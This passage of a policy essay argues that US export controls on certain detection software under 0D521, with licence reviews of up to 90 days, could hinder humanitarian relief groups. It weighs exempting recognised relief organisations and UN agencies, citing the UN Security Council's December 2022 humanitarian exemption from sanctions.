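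The argument that export controls hurt relief groups rests more on how the rules work than on recorded cases. Under 0D521, an American charity would have needed a licence to send a covered program to its own field office in Bangladesh, and a university would have needed one to show the code to most of its foreign students. American rules give agencies up to 90 days to decide an application, which is manageable for a charity that applies before an emergency but far too long for one that applies during it. Few relief groups can have been affected, since few programs had all four features. A broader rule that covered modern detectors would also cover the ones that count tents for Médecins Sans Frontières.

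Lawmakers could limit this damage by exempting recognised relief organisations and UN agencies from export rules. The UN Security Council did something similar in December 2022, when it exempted humanitarian aid from the asset freezes in its sanctions after relief organisations had complained for years that banks were refusing their payments. Human rights investigators would be harder to include, because they often work in small groups without official recognition, and the governments they investigate would dispute their status.
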